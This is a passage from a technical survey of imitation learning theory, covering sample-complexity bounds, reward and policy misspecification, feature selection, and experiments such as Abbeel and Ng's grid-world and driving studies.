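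The expert always turns correctly and earns 1. If a junction has not come up in any of the learner's n rounds, nothing in the data depends on its correct turn, so the learner guesses wrong with probability 1/2. A given junction fails to come up with probability (1−q)^n, so averaged over all possible towns, the expected loss is at least

N · q · (1/2)(1−q)^n = 2ε(1−q)^n.

Since (1−q)^n ≥ 1 − qn, the loss exceeds ε whenever n is below N/(8ε). At least one town must be as bad as the average. There are S = 3N + 3 states, so the number of rounds needed is of order S/ε. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires at least 12,500 rounds. Solving 2ε(1−q)^n = ε exactly gives about 17,300.

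This reward has a single feature, which indicates arrival at a destination. Every demonstration gives the same total of 1, so one is enough to estimate μ_E without error. The learner then knows exactly what to match but does not know which turn to take at a new junction. Querying the expert is no better than trying a turn and seeing where it leads, because either reveals the correct turn at that junction and nothing about the others. A clone that copies recorded turns and guesses elsewhere already achieves the smallest possible average loss, so knowing the reward does not help here.

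The theorem is consistent with the guarantees for known dynamics, because the hidden turns are the dynamics. A learner that knew them could plan a route to the destination from every junction and would need no rounds. Viano and colleagues note that their bound does not apply to text generation, where the dynamics are known because each action appends a token to the text so far. The theorem is also consistent with the linear-MDP bounds. The turns lead to 2N + 2 different places, so describing them linearly takes at least that many features, and d grows with the number of junctions.

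The result depends on the episode having a second step. Joshi and co-authors showed in 2026 that demonstrations are enough in one-step episodes if the learner has a small class of candidate rewards that contains the true one, even if no small class of policies contains the expert's. With one step, the reward function directly ranks the available actions, so a learner that knew it exactly would need no demonstrations. In the town, both turns earn zero reward at the junction and differ only in where they lead.

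### When the expert's value function is enough

Viano and colleagues show that interaction does suffice if the learner has a class 𝒬 of candidate functions that contains the expert's action-value function Q_E. This function gives the expected remaining reward from taking an action and then following the expert, so it contains information about both the dynamics and the reward. In the town, Q_E is 1 for the correct turn at each junction and 0 for the other. A class that covers all possible towns needs 2^N functions, so the logarithm of its size is proportional to N. A bound that depends on this logarithm therefore doesn't conflict with the theorem.

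Their algorithm, OVI, starts from a standard identity for the imitation gap:

V(π_E) − V(π) = Σ_t E[Q_E(s_t, a_t^E) − Q_E(s_t, a_t)].

Here the states s_t come from the learner's policy, a_t^E is the action the expert would take in s_t, and a_t is the action the learner takes. The identity follows from replacing the expert's actions with the learner's one step at a time and adding up the changes in return. The sum runs over the learner's states, so the learner has to ask the expert what to do in them, which recorded demonstrations do not allow.

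OVI builds its policy one step at a time. It runs the policy it has already fixed for steps 1 to t−1, collects the states it reaches at step t, and obtains the expert's action in each. It then solves a game in which an opponent picks the function in 𝒬 that most favors the expert's actions over the learner's. Since Q_E is in 𝒬, doing well against this opponent limits the true loss. If the functions in 𝒬 are linear in a set of features, the learner is again matching feature expectations, separately at each step and on its own states.

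With total reward between 0 and R, OVI needs on the order of H⁵R⁴ log A · log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε⁴ expert queries, up to logarithmic factors. If 𝒬 is convex, this falls to H³R²/ε² times the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate 𝒬 closely. For linear functions of d features, this logarithm is roughly proportional to d, so OVI needs on the order of dH³R²/ε² queries and H times as many environment steps. These bounds grow much more slowly with d than the d³ bounds of the methods for linear MDPs, and the dynamics need not be linear as long as Q_E is. However, the expert has to be available throughout training.

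The table lists what a learner can achieve when H > 1, given a finite class that contains the true reward, the expert's value function or the expert's policy. "Yes" means the required data grows only with the logarithm of the class size, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and, for value functions, log A.

| The class contains | Recorded demonstrations only | Interaction with expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | No | No |
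| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |

The "No" for value functions with recorded demonstrations comes from another two-step problem, in which the learner needs on the order of S/ε demonstrations even though a class of two functions covers every case. The difficulty is that several actions can have the same value under Q_E although the expert uses only one of them. A learner that works out its policy from values alone gives these actions equal probability, so it often reaches states that the expert never visits. In one example with three states, any such learner loses at least 0.25 in expected return, however many demonstrations it has. Recorded demonstrations are enough if the expert is optimal and visits all the relevant states often enough, but Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice.

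## When the true reward is not linear in the features

The guarantees for feature matching assume that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, except for Syed and Schapire's theorem, which allows for some error. A designer will almost always leave something out or combine the features in the wrong way. The resulting loss can grow in proportion to the horizon, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

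### The added loss

For any weight vector w, let u(s) = r(s) − w·φ(s) be the residual, the part of the true reward that the weighted features miss. Linearity of expectation gives

V(π_E) − V(π) = w·(μ_E − μ(π)) + E[Σ_t γ^t u(s_t) | π_E] − E[Σ_t γ^t u(s_t) | π].

Suppose that |u(s)| ≤ ε_R in every state. Then each of the last two expectations lies between −ε_R/(1−γ) and ε_R/(1−γ), so

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ w·(μ_E − μ(π)) + 2ε_R/(1−γ).

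Matching controls the first term but not the second. Syed and Schapire define the representation error ε_R as the largest |u(s)| under the allowed w that minimizes it, and their theorem includes the term 2ε_R/(1−γ).

Abbeel and Ng state only that the extra loss is O(‖ε‖_∞), where ε is their symbol for the residual. This agrees with the bound 2ε_R/(1−γ), because the factor 2/(1−γ) is constant for fixed γ and is omitted in O-notation. The factor is 20 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, a residual of only 0.01 per step can add a loss of 2, when the largest possible return is 100. As a share of the largest return, the added loss is at most 2ε_R whatever the horizon.

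The inequality holds for every w, even those outside the budget, and the w that minimizes the residual within the budget does not always give the best bound. Suppose the true reward is twice the speed feature and the budget is ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1. The best allowed weight on speed is 1, which leaves a residual of up to 1. With γ = 0.9, the added term is 20, as large as the largest possible return. The true weight of 2 leaves no residual and only doubles the matching error. So ε_R greatly overstates the problem when the reward is linear but slightly over budget.

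### Why more demonstrations do not help

Suppose a driver starts at a junction, chooses one of two streets and stays on it forever. The junction and both streets have identical features. The residual is 0 at the junction, ε_R on the first street and −ε_R on the second, and the expert takes the first street. All policies have the same feature expectations, so a learner that takes the second street matches the expert perfectly. It loses

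2γε_R/(1−γ),

which is 1.98 for γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.01.

This is 0.02 less than the general bound because the expert and the learner start in the same place and receive the same reward there. When the features and rewards depend only on the state, the starting-state terms cancel in every problem, so the general bound improves to 2γε_R/(1−γ), which the two streets attain exactly.

Demonstrations cannot help a learner that sees only features, because it already knows μ_E without them. Such a learner takes the first street with the same probability p whichever street is better. If the expert takes the better street, the learner's expected loss is 1−p times the maximum when the first street is better and p times the maximum when the second is. In one of these cases, the expected loss is therefore at least γε_R/(1−γ), half of the bound. A learner that records which street the expert took can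 avoid this loss by copying the choice.

A matching learner can do worse than the expert even when the features describe the reward exactly wherever the expert goes. If the residual is 0 on the first street, which the expert takes, and −ε_R on the second, the learner can lose γε_R/(1−γ). A similar question arises in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025), where the learner fits action values from recorded demonstrations. A worst-case error in those values adds a term of the same order to the paper's bounds. The paper treats this uniform accuracy requirement as too strong to be interesting, and leaves open whether accuracy on the state-action pairs that the expert visits would be enough.

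### When a missing feature does no harm

The worst case requires the expert and the learner to spend their time in very different places. Let d_E and d_π be their occupancy measures over states. The loss caused by the residual is

(1/(1−γ)) Σ_s (d_E(s) − d_π(s)) u(s).

Because both occupancy measures sum to 1, adding a constant to u changes nothing. The loss is therefore at most

(1/(1−γ)) · TV(d_E, d_π) · (max u − min u),

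where TV is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences. Since the two policies share a starting distribution, TV is at most γ, and the range of u is at most 2ε_R. Substituting these values gives the worst-case bound again.

The exact expression can be zero even if the residual and the TV distance are both large. For example, leaving out a rain feature does no harm even if the passenger hates rain, because no driver can change the weather. More generally, a missing feature is harmless if the learner and the expert have the same expected total for it, or if it is a linear combination of the included features.

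Suppose the passenger also dislikes driving within a metre of pedestrians, but the designer forgets to include this as a feature. The true weights are (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on collisions, right lane and speed, and −0.4 on being near a pedestrian. With γ = 0.9, the patient driver is the expert and has a pedestrian total of 0.2. The learner matches the expert's feature expectations of (0, 10, 5) exactly, but it takes a street past a school and has a pedestrian total of 3. The expert's return is 3.92 and the learner's is 2.8. Suppose also that the TV distance between their occupancy measures is 0.3.

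| Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|
| Worst-case bound with ε_R = 0.4 | 8 |
| Worst-case bound after adding a constant feature, ε_R = 0.2 | 4 |
| Bound using TV and the range of the residual | 1.2 |
| Actual loss | 1.12 |

The constant feature in the second row equals 1 in every state. Its weight of −0.2 centres the residual on zero, so that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. As long as trips do not end early, the feature's total is the same under every policy, so it adds nothing to the matching error.

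Adjusting the weights on the listed features can also partly compensate for the missing feature. If cars come near pedestrians only in the right lane, lowering the lane weight from 0.3 to 0.1 also reduces ε_R to 0.2. If every right-lane step were near a pedestrian, a lane weight of −0.1 would describe the reward exactly, and ε_R would be 0.

The TV distance bound explains why an omission is harmful or harmless, but it is hard to use as a check in advance because the number of demonstrations needed to estimate d_E state by state grows with the number of states.

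An omission can also cancel v*, the improvement that Syed and Schapire guarantee over a poor expert. For the careless expert, v* was 0.83. With γ = 0.9, this guaranteed improvement disappears once ε_R exceeds about 0.042, even with no other errors.

### When the expert and the learner use different features

A designer may know what matters but give the learner sensors that cannot measure it. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies this case. The true reward is w·φ(s) with ‖w‖_2 = 1, but the learner observes Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that might drop some features or merge several into one reading.

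The learner cannot detect a difference Δ between its own feature expectations and the expert's if AΔ = 0. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as the largest loss that an undetectable difference of length 1 can cause:

ρ = max { w·v : Av = 0, ‖v‖_2 ≤ 1 }.

ρ is also the length of the part of w that points in directions the learner cannot see, divided by the length of w. ρ is 0 if the learner sees everything relevant to the reward and 1 if it sees nothing relevant. In the pedestrian example, the weight vector has length 0.735 and the learner misses a component of length 0.4, so ρ = 0.4/0.735 ≈ 0.54.

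If the learner matches its own version of the features to within ε, Haug and colleagues prove that its true return differs from the expert's by less than

ε/σ + ρ·D.

Here D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to every undetectable direction. If a sensor reports speed at one tenth of its true value, σ can be 0.1, and a matching error of ε in the reported speed can correspond to a true error of 10ε.

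The second term is often larger than necessary, because D includes differences in features that the learner does see. With four features in [0,1] and γ = 0.9, D can be as large as 20. In the original units of the pedestrian example, the term could then be 0.4 × 20 = 8. But the pedestrian total lies between 0 and 10, so the unseen part can account for a loss of at most 0.4 × 10 = 4. This tighter bound follows from the same proof, because ρ is applied only to the part of Δ that the learner cannot see.

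Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row. The rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, up to scaling, and every cell is equally likely at the start. An agent must move left or right at each step. The learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell, where the reward is zero, so ρ = 1.

The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image goes left, alternates between the first two cells, and has the same total for the learner's feature. A learner that matches this total could therefore learn either policy. With γ = 0.9 and the rewards unscaled, the optimal policy's return is 6.2 and its mirror image's is −6.2.

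In such cases, an expert may improve the learner's worst outcome by demonstrating a worse policy. Suppose the expert goes to the middle and then alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, for a return of 2.1. The only other deterministic policy with the same feature expectations is its mirror image, which has a return of −2.1. The worst outcome therefore improves from −6.2 to −2.1.

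A more direct remedy is to give the learner another feature, for instance by installing a sensor. Haug and colleagues propose repeatedly adding whichever available feature reduces ρ the most. In 100 random grid worlds with 70 available features each, this method clearly outperformed adding features at random and came close to a much slower method that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature. However, calculating ρ requires the true weights, so the method suits a teacher who knows the reward but can't simply transmit it, rather than a designer who doesn't know the weights.

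In Haug and colleagues' other experiments, learners with randomly chosen matrices often performed well even when the teaching risk was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic for typical problems. Learners also did better with larger γ. This is compatible with the bound's factor 1/(1−γ) because they measured performance as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, which also tends to grow with the horizon. They explain that with little discounting, a learner can do well by finding a rewarding place eventually rather than quickly.

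### How many features to use

Adding features can reduce ε_R, but the learner then has more feature expectations to estimate. If the learner can match its estimates exactly, the loss is at most the sampling error plus 2ε_R/(1−γ). How fast the sampling error grows with the number of features k depends on the normalization.

Suppose ε_R is 0.05 with 10 features, 0.01 with 64 and 0.002 with 1,000. All features lie in [0,1], γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The table gives the bound on the total loss under two constraints on the weights. The bound for ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 uses the union bound in the maximum norm, and the bound for ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1 uses the vector bound, which grows with √k for features in [0,1].

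| Features k | 2ε_R/(1−γ) | ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, m = 1,000 | ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1, m = 1,000 | ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, m = 100,000 | ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1, m = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 2.72 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| 64 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 4.56 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 17.3 | 0.11 | 1.76 |

With 1,000 demonstrations, the longest list gives the best bound under the first budget and the worst under the second. With 100,000 demonstrations, 64 features give the best bound under the second budget. The horizon does not affect these choices if feature totals can range up to 1/(1−γ), because both sources of error are then proportional to the horizon.

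The columns for ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 assume that the weights still satisfy this constraint when features are added. If achieving ε_R = 0.002 with 1,000 features required weights with a 1-norm of 3, the sampling error would triple. The bound for 1,000 demonstrations would then be 2.22, and using 64 features would give a lower bound.

Longer lists can also make it harder for a learner to beat the expert. The learner must outperform the expert on each new feature too, so v* can only stay the same or fall. In Abbeel and Ng's grid world, the learner also needed fewer demonstrations when it was told which of the 64 features affected the reward.

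Adding negated copies of the features avoids the trade-off because it requires no extra demonstrations. Syed and Schapire show that nonnegative weights on the features and their negations give an ε_R no larger than weights of either sign on the original features would. Leaving out the copies when a sign is uncertain can substantially increase ε_R. If the passenger's true weight on speed is −0.2 and the designer allows only nonnegative weights, the best allowed weight on speed may be 0, which leaves a residual of up to 0.2 per step.

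Designers can also handle some nonlinear rewards by adding products of features. A passenger might mind speed only near pedestrians, and the product of the speed and pedestrian features expresses this exactly. Adding all squares and pairwise products to 64 features gives 2,144. Under ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, the maximum-norm sample requirement rises by only 45%, because it depends on log k. Abbeel and Ng left both nonlinear rewards and the automatic choice of features as open problems. Adding products partly addresses the first problem if the designer knows which kinds of combinations to include.

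### Tabular features, kernels and general reward classes

Using one indicator feature for each state-action pair makes ε_R zero if the weight budget is large enough. But the matching bound is then of order H√(S/m). With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the largest possible return is H, so ignoring constants, the bound is below it only when the number of demonstrations m exceeds the number of states S.

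If a kernel's feature vectors have bounded length, the sampling error depends on the limit on the size of the weights and not on the number of features, so the designer chooses that limit instead. A higher limit lets the learner fit rewards that change more sharply from state to state, which can reduce ε_R but requires more demonstrations.

The same approach works without any features. Ho and colleagues define the learner's task for an arbitrary class of cost functions, which are negated rewards. The learner minimizes the largest amount by which its cost exceeds the expert's under any function in the class. Feature matching is the special case in which the class is the set of linear functions of the features with bounded weights. The guarantee depends on the true cost being in the class.

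For a finite class of N rewards, the union bound shows that a number of demonstrations growing with log N is enough. The same number suffices for every weighted average of the N rewards, because the average's estimation error cannot exceed the largest error among them. The features can therefore be any candidate reward functions, however complicated.

For an infinite class, we can choose a finite list such that every reward in the class is within κ of some reward on the list in every state. The smallest possible length of this list is the covering number N(κ). Replacing a reward by its nearest neighbour on the list changes its estimation error by at most 2κH, for the same reason that a residual of ε_R adds at most 2ε_R/(1−γ) to the loss. If κ = ε/(8H), it is therefore enough to estimate each listed reward to within ε/4, which requires

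m ≥ (8H²/ε²) log(2N(κ)/δ).

The estimation error is then at most ε/2 for every reward in the class.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove a bound of this kind for long-run average rewards. They assume that the starting state's influence on the expert's trajectories fades quickly, so that steps far apart in time are nearly independent. The error bound then shrinks with the square root of the total number of recorded steps divided by a factor that is larger when this influence fades more slowly. It grows with the square root of the log covering number. The result applies to both neural-network rewards and kernel rewards with q features. For kernel rewards, the bound grows as √q up to logarithms, but vector concentration removes the √q factor when the features have bounded length.

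Chen and colleagues measure success by the largest difference in average reward over the chosen class. If the true reward is outside the class, even a difference of zero does not bound the error from the part of the true reward that the class leaves out. Li and colleagues, whose bound also contains the log covering number, explicitly assume that the true reward belongs to the class. They point out that if the class contains only one reward, the learner can maximize it directly without demonstrations. A smaller class therefore needs fewer demonstrations but is more likely to exclude the true reward.

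For general classes, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster rate for a modified objective, which has one penalty for large rewards and another for departing from a reference policy. The regularized gap, which includes these penalties, shrinks as 1/m in the number of demonstrations m, even for experts that act at random. However, the ordinary imitation gap can exceed the regularized gap by the size of the penalties. For rewards between −1 and 1, the reward penalty alone can reach αH/2, where α is its strength.

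Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour for linear rewards, which has the same 1/m rate and allows misspecification. It bounds the excess risk, which compares the learner with the best model in the class. The bound therefore describes how quickly the learner approaches the best model, but not how good that model is.

### Misspecified rewards and misspecified policies

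A learner can also fail because it cannot behave like the expert. A reward class is misspecified if it does not contain the true reward, and a policy class is misspecified if it does not contain the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only the policy class is misspecified. Its examples include a self-driving car that cannot read hand gestures at a junction and a robot whose body cannot reproduce a human movement. Even a robot of the same model as the demonstrator's may differ from it because of wear or manufacturing faults.

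Abbeel and Ng's grid-world experiments already contained an example. Two of their comparison methods used the same action probabilities everywhere within a block of cells, and neither reached the expert's performance because no policy with that restriction could.

Feature matching tolerates a restricted policy class fairly well if the reward really is linear. Suppose the learner picks the policy in its class Π whose feature expectations are closest to the estimate μ̂_E in the maximum norm, and the estimate is within η of μ_E. Two applications of the triangle inequality show that for ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, the loss is at most

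min_{π in Π} ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖_∞ + 2η.

The first term can be zero even if the learner cannot copy the expert's actions, because the learner only has to match the expert's k feature totals. But if the learner's car cannot drive below 60% of the speed limit, the closest it can come to the patient driver's (0, 10, 5) may be (0, 10, 6). The term is then 1, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

For a class of all rewards in [0,1], the learner has to approximate the whole occupancy measure. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give an algorithm, STILE, whose loss is at most

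(3/(1−γ)) min_{π in Π} ‖d_π − d_E‖_1

plus a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√m. Here the occupancy measures count state-action pairs. STILE requires known dynamics and compares every pair of policies in the class, which is impractical for large classes. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also cite a lower bound by Jia and co-authors, which shows that learning can be infeasible in general. For some classes of 2^H policies that exclude the expert, any algorithm that comes within 1/4 of the best return needs a number of queries proportional to 2^H.

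Their second algorithm, GUITAR, avoids the exhaustive comparison by practising from states in the expert's demonstrations. Even with unlimited demonstrations and practice, its bound on the loss contains the term Hε_Π. The number ε_Π compares the best one-step improvement available to any policy with the best available within the policy class. It is averaged over the expert's states and takes the worst case over rewards and learned policies. Because ε_Π includes the later consequences of an action, it can be as large as H, unlike the per-step error ε_R, and Hε_Π can be as large as H².

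Behavioural cloning does not use a reward class, so only the policy class can be misspecified. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers every reward whose total lies between 0 and 1. If each state records the full history, the worst loss over these rewards is exactly the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories. Keeping the loss small for all of these rewards therefore requires a policy class that can approximate the expert's entire behaviour.

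Let ε_mis be the distance from the expert to the best policy in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions over trajectories. They show that the ρ-estimator, which compares candidate policies by their probabilities for whole trajectories, loses only a constant times ε_mis when demonstrations are unlimited. Ordinary cloning with the logarithmic loss can lose on the order of ε_mis√H, even when the class contains a much better policy. Cloning avoids this problem when the class contains the expert's policy.

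Changing the loss function does not solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits each step in turn can have a squared Hellinger distance of order H times the best policy's. As they acknowledge, their example does not show how large the effect is when the misspecification is substantial, because the best policy's squared distance is only 2^(−H). The ρ-estimator avoids the factor of H but is impractical to compute for large classes.

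The table lists the bounds that remain with unlimited demonstrations and computation. The last two rows assume total reward between 0 and 1, while the others use per-step rewards.

| Learner | What the class excludes | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | True reward | At most 2γε_R/(1−γ) |
| Feature matching, ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 | Expert's policy | At most min_π ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖_∞ |
| STILE | Expert's policy | At most (3/(1−γ)) min_π ‖d_π − d_E‖_1 |
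| GUITAR | Expert's policy | At most Hε_Π |
| Cloning with the logarithmic loss | Expert's policy | Of order ε_mis√H in some problems |
| ρ-estimator | Expert's policy | At most of order ε_mis |

If the reward and policy classes are both wrong, the losses for feature matching add up, and adding a feature can reduce one loss while increasing the other. Suppose the designer adds the pedestrian feature, but the car's sensors cannot detect pedestrians. The reward is now linear in the listed features, so ε_R is zero. But if the car has no policy that avoids pedestrians as well as the expert does, its best match still has a higher pedestrian total than the expert, and the passenger is no better off. Removing the loss would also require a sensor that lets the car respond to pedestrians while driving.

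## What experiments show about the bounds

Experiments can show how far a worst-case bound on the number of demonstrations overstates what a typical problem needs, and whether errors shrink at the predicted rate. They cannot confirm the bound, because it applies to every problem that meets its assumptions and an experiment tests only a few.

| Experiment | What varies | Part of the theory it tests |
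|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, grid world | Demonstrations, number of features | Scaling in m and k |
| *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* | Demonstrations, problem size, rounding of rewards | Scaling in m, inexact rewards |
| Swamy and colleagues, simulated robots | Demonstrations, method | Small m at a long horizon |
| Li and colleagues, simulated robots | Method | Use of a fixed set of demonstrations |
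| Abbeel and Ng, driving | Driving style | Matching the estimate |
| Syed and Schapire, driving | Quality of the expert | One-sided guarantee |
| Brown and Niekum | Demonstrations, policy | Size of the Hoeffding bound |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the horizon or removes a feature that matters. Xu and colleagues' runs with a single demonstration and Haug and colleagues' tests with hidden features come closest.

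### The grid world

Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature for each block. The agent tries to move in one of four directions, but 30% of the time the action fails and it makes a random move. Each block's weight is zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a typical problem has about six rewarding blocks. They rescaled the weights to sum to 1 and discarded problems with fewer than two rewarding blocks. Episodes start in a random cell, γ is 0.99, and the expert is optimal.

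One experiment measured the learner's return as a share of the expert's for 1 to 100,000 demonstrations, averaged over 20 random problems. It compared this learner with three others that copy actions. The first takes the expert's action in any cell where it has seen the expert, and acts at random elsewhere. The other two treat all the cells in a block alike. The second chooses actions with the frequencies the expert used in that block, and the third always takes the expert's most frequent action there.

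Feature matching approached the expert's return after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. This fits the theory, since the grid has far more cells than features. The cell-by-cell copier, which has 16,384 cells to learn, did worse at first than the two block-based copiers, which pool observations within a block. But the block-based copiers' restricted policies never reached the expert's return.

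The number of demonstrations is far below the worst-case bound. For a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible return, Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires about 100,500 demonstrations, just past the right-hand edge of their plot. This comparison understates the gap. The agent is in only one block at a time, so its reward per step is at most the largest single weight, typically about 0.3 when six random weights sum to 1. A loss of 0.1 per step is then at least a third of the expert's return. Guaranteeing 90% of the expert's return would take a tolerance of about 0.03, for which the theorem requires more than a million demonstrations.

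Part of the difference arises because every feature vector here has length 1, which reduces the requirement by a factor of about 21. The theorem also covers every weight vector in the budget, whereas each test problem has one sparse reward. Errors on the roughly 58 blocks without a reward matter only if they lead the learner to a worse policy.

The planner probably matters even more. A single trajectory can reveal a block that the expert heads for and stays in. Given the dynamics and a reward for reaching this block, a planner will find a route to it from every cell in the grid, so even rough weights can produce a good policy. Low variance in the expert's return may be another reason, since Li and colleagues' bound then requires fewer demonstrations, but the grid-world results do not include that variance.

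Abbeel and Ng's way of measuring performance also favors the algorithm. The plot shows the best policy in the set that the algorithm returned, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. A learner without the true reward would have to use the mixed policy, which cannot do better than the best policy in the set. It is unclear how much lower the mixed policy's curve would have been.

In a second version of the experiment, Abbeel and Ng gave the algorithm a list of the blocks that carried a reward, but not the sizes of the rewards. This reduced the number of features from 64 to about six, and the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations. The number of demonstrations their theorem requires also falls, to about 6,600, one fifteenth of the original. The maximum-norm bound falls only from 1,570 to 1,100, and the bound for feature vectors of length 1 does not fall. Because the experiment compared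 only two feature counts, it cannot show whether the number of demonstrations needed grows as k, the number of features, or as log k.

The algorithm probably does better because it no longer fits noise in the irrelevant features. Euclidean distance weights every block equally, so the full version also fits chance visits to blocks without rewards. But the list of rewarding blocks is valuable information that a designer may not have.

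Abbeel and Ng tested the number of rounds separately by giving the algorithm the expert's exact feature expectations. With features averaged per step, both versions came within a distance of 0.04 in at most 30 rounds, averaged over 40 runs. The general bound for that distance is 40,000 rounds, even without its unnecessary logarithm. The bound falls to 1,250 rounds when we use the fact that the agent is always in exactly one block.

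### How the error falls with more demonstrations

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* provides a cleaner test of how error scales with m. Its largest experiment used 50 random problems, each with 300 states, five actions and five steps. It used three sets of demonstrations for each problem and sample size. The learner knows the reward and tries to match the expert's return distribution rather than its feature expectations. But the estimate of that distribution also comes from averaging over whole demonstrations, and its error should also shrink as 1/√m.

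The table compares the measured error, in Wasserstein distance, with a 1/√m curve that starts from the error at 20 demonstrations. The last column is for a clone that copies actions and takes into account the reward collected so far.

| Demonstrations | Error of the estimate | 1/√m curve | Error of the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| 80 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.165 |
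| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.165 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.166 |

The agreement is very close. The clone hardly improves because it has to learn an action for each of more than 60,000 combinations of step, state and accumulated reward, and 10,000 demonstrations contain only 50,000 actions. The experiment did not include the matching step, which would have been slow for a problem of this size. By the triangle inequality, an exact matcher's error would be at most about twice the estimate's error.

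Copying did better than matching in a small problem with two states, two actions and five steps. With 10,000 demonstrations, the copying learner's error was 0.005 and the matching learner's was 0.011. Both methods rounded rewards to multiples of 0.05. Rounding to multiples of 0.5 raised the errors to 0.022 and 0.106 respectively, and the matching learner's error barely changed after 300 demonstrations. More data cannot correct an inaccurately represented reward, just as it cannot reduce the representation error ε_R in feature matching.

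### Long episodes and few demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues compared plain matching with replay estimation, which smooths the estimate of the expert's behavior using simulated runs of a clone, 100 in these experiments. The tasks were to control simulated walking and hopping robots in episodes of about 1,000 steps, given 6, 12 or 18 demonstrations. They repeated each training run five times and averaged each result over ten episodes.

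With 12 demonstrations of the ordinary walking task, every version of replay estimation nearly matched the expert, while plain matching made hardly any progress. When Swamy and colleagues added random noise to the robot's actions at every step, replay estimation still matched the expert and plain matching did not. The paper plots the returns as curves but does not list the values. After publishing the results, they tuned plain matching further and fixed bugs in their own method. The gap on the noisy tasks narrowed, but replay estimation remained well ahead.

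The result agrees with the direction of the theory, but the theory does not explain it. Ignoring constants and the number of states, replay estimation has a smaller bound than plain matching only when the number of demonstrations, m, exceeds the horizon, H. Here m is 12 and H is about 1,000, so both methods have the same guarantee. An appendix to the paper puts the crossover at √H, or about 32 demonstrations. This appears to be an algebra mistake, and the experiments used fewer demonstrations than even that.

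Replay estimation therefore helps long before the worst-case rates predict it should. It also helped in the ordinary walking task, which is nearly deterministic, although the paper's theoretical examples rely on random transitions. Swamy and colleagues suggest that randomness in the starting state is enough for it to help. Their implementation also differs from the theorem. For example, it trains the clone on 10 of the 12 demonstrations instead of half, and then uses all 12 for matching.

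In a separate experiment, Swamy and colleagues tested cloning in unfamiliar states. The expert always starts from rest, but they gave the learner a random initial velocity with a spread of about 10⁻⁷. This tiny change greatly reduced the clone's return, and both plain matching and replay estimation outperformed cloning.

Li and colleagues used 64 demonstrations for each of three simulated robots and averaged the results over three random seeds. They compared cloning with three methods that also interact with the environment: GAIL, from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*; OPT-AIL, from 2024; and their own MB-AIL, which learns a model of the dynamics. The table gives each method's return as a share of the expert's.

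| Robot | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79% | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| Walker2d | 58% | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| Humanoid | 6% | 27% | 34% | 99% |

The number of demonstrations is the same throughout, so these results do not test scaling with m. They show that 64 demonstrations of the humanoid contain enough information to nearly match the expert. The other methods' low scores on that task must therefore come mostly from how they use the demonstrations and environment interaction, which a bound on statistical error does not cover.

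### Driving without a true reward

In Abbeel and Ng's driving study, one of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The car has five actions, which steer it into one of the three lanes or off the road on either side. It moves at a fixed speed, faster than the other traffic, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds with 15 features, then chose one of its policies by inspection.

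Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner reproduced every driving style, and they published frequencies for six of the features. The table gives the share of time steps with a collision and the largest difference between demonstrator and learner in any of the six frequencies.

| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learner | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.042 (left lane) |
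| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.147 (middle lane) |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0 | 0 | 0.039 (right lane) |
| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.028 (off-road right) |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.006 (collisions) |

The learner only loosely matches the feature expectations of the demonstrator who tries to hit cars. The demonstrator spent 46.7% of the time in the middle lane, and the learner spent 32.0%. If the true reward were time in the middle lane, the learner's return would be almost a third lower than the demonstrator's, even though its driving looks right to an observer.

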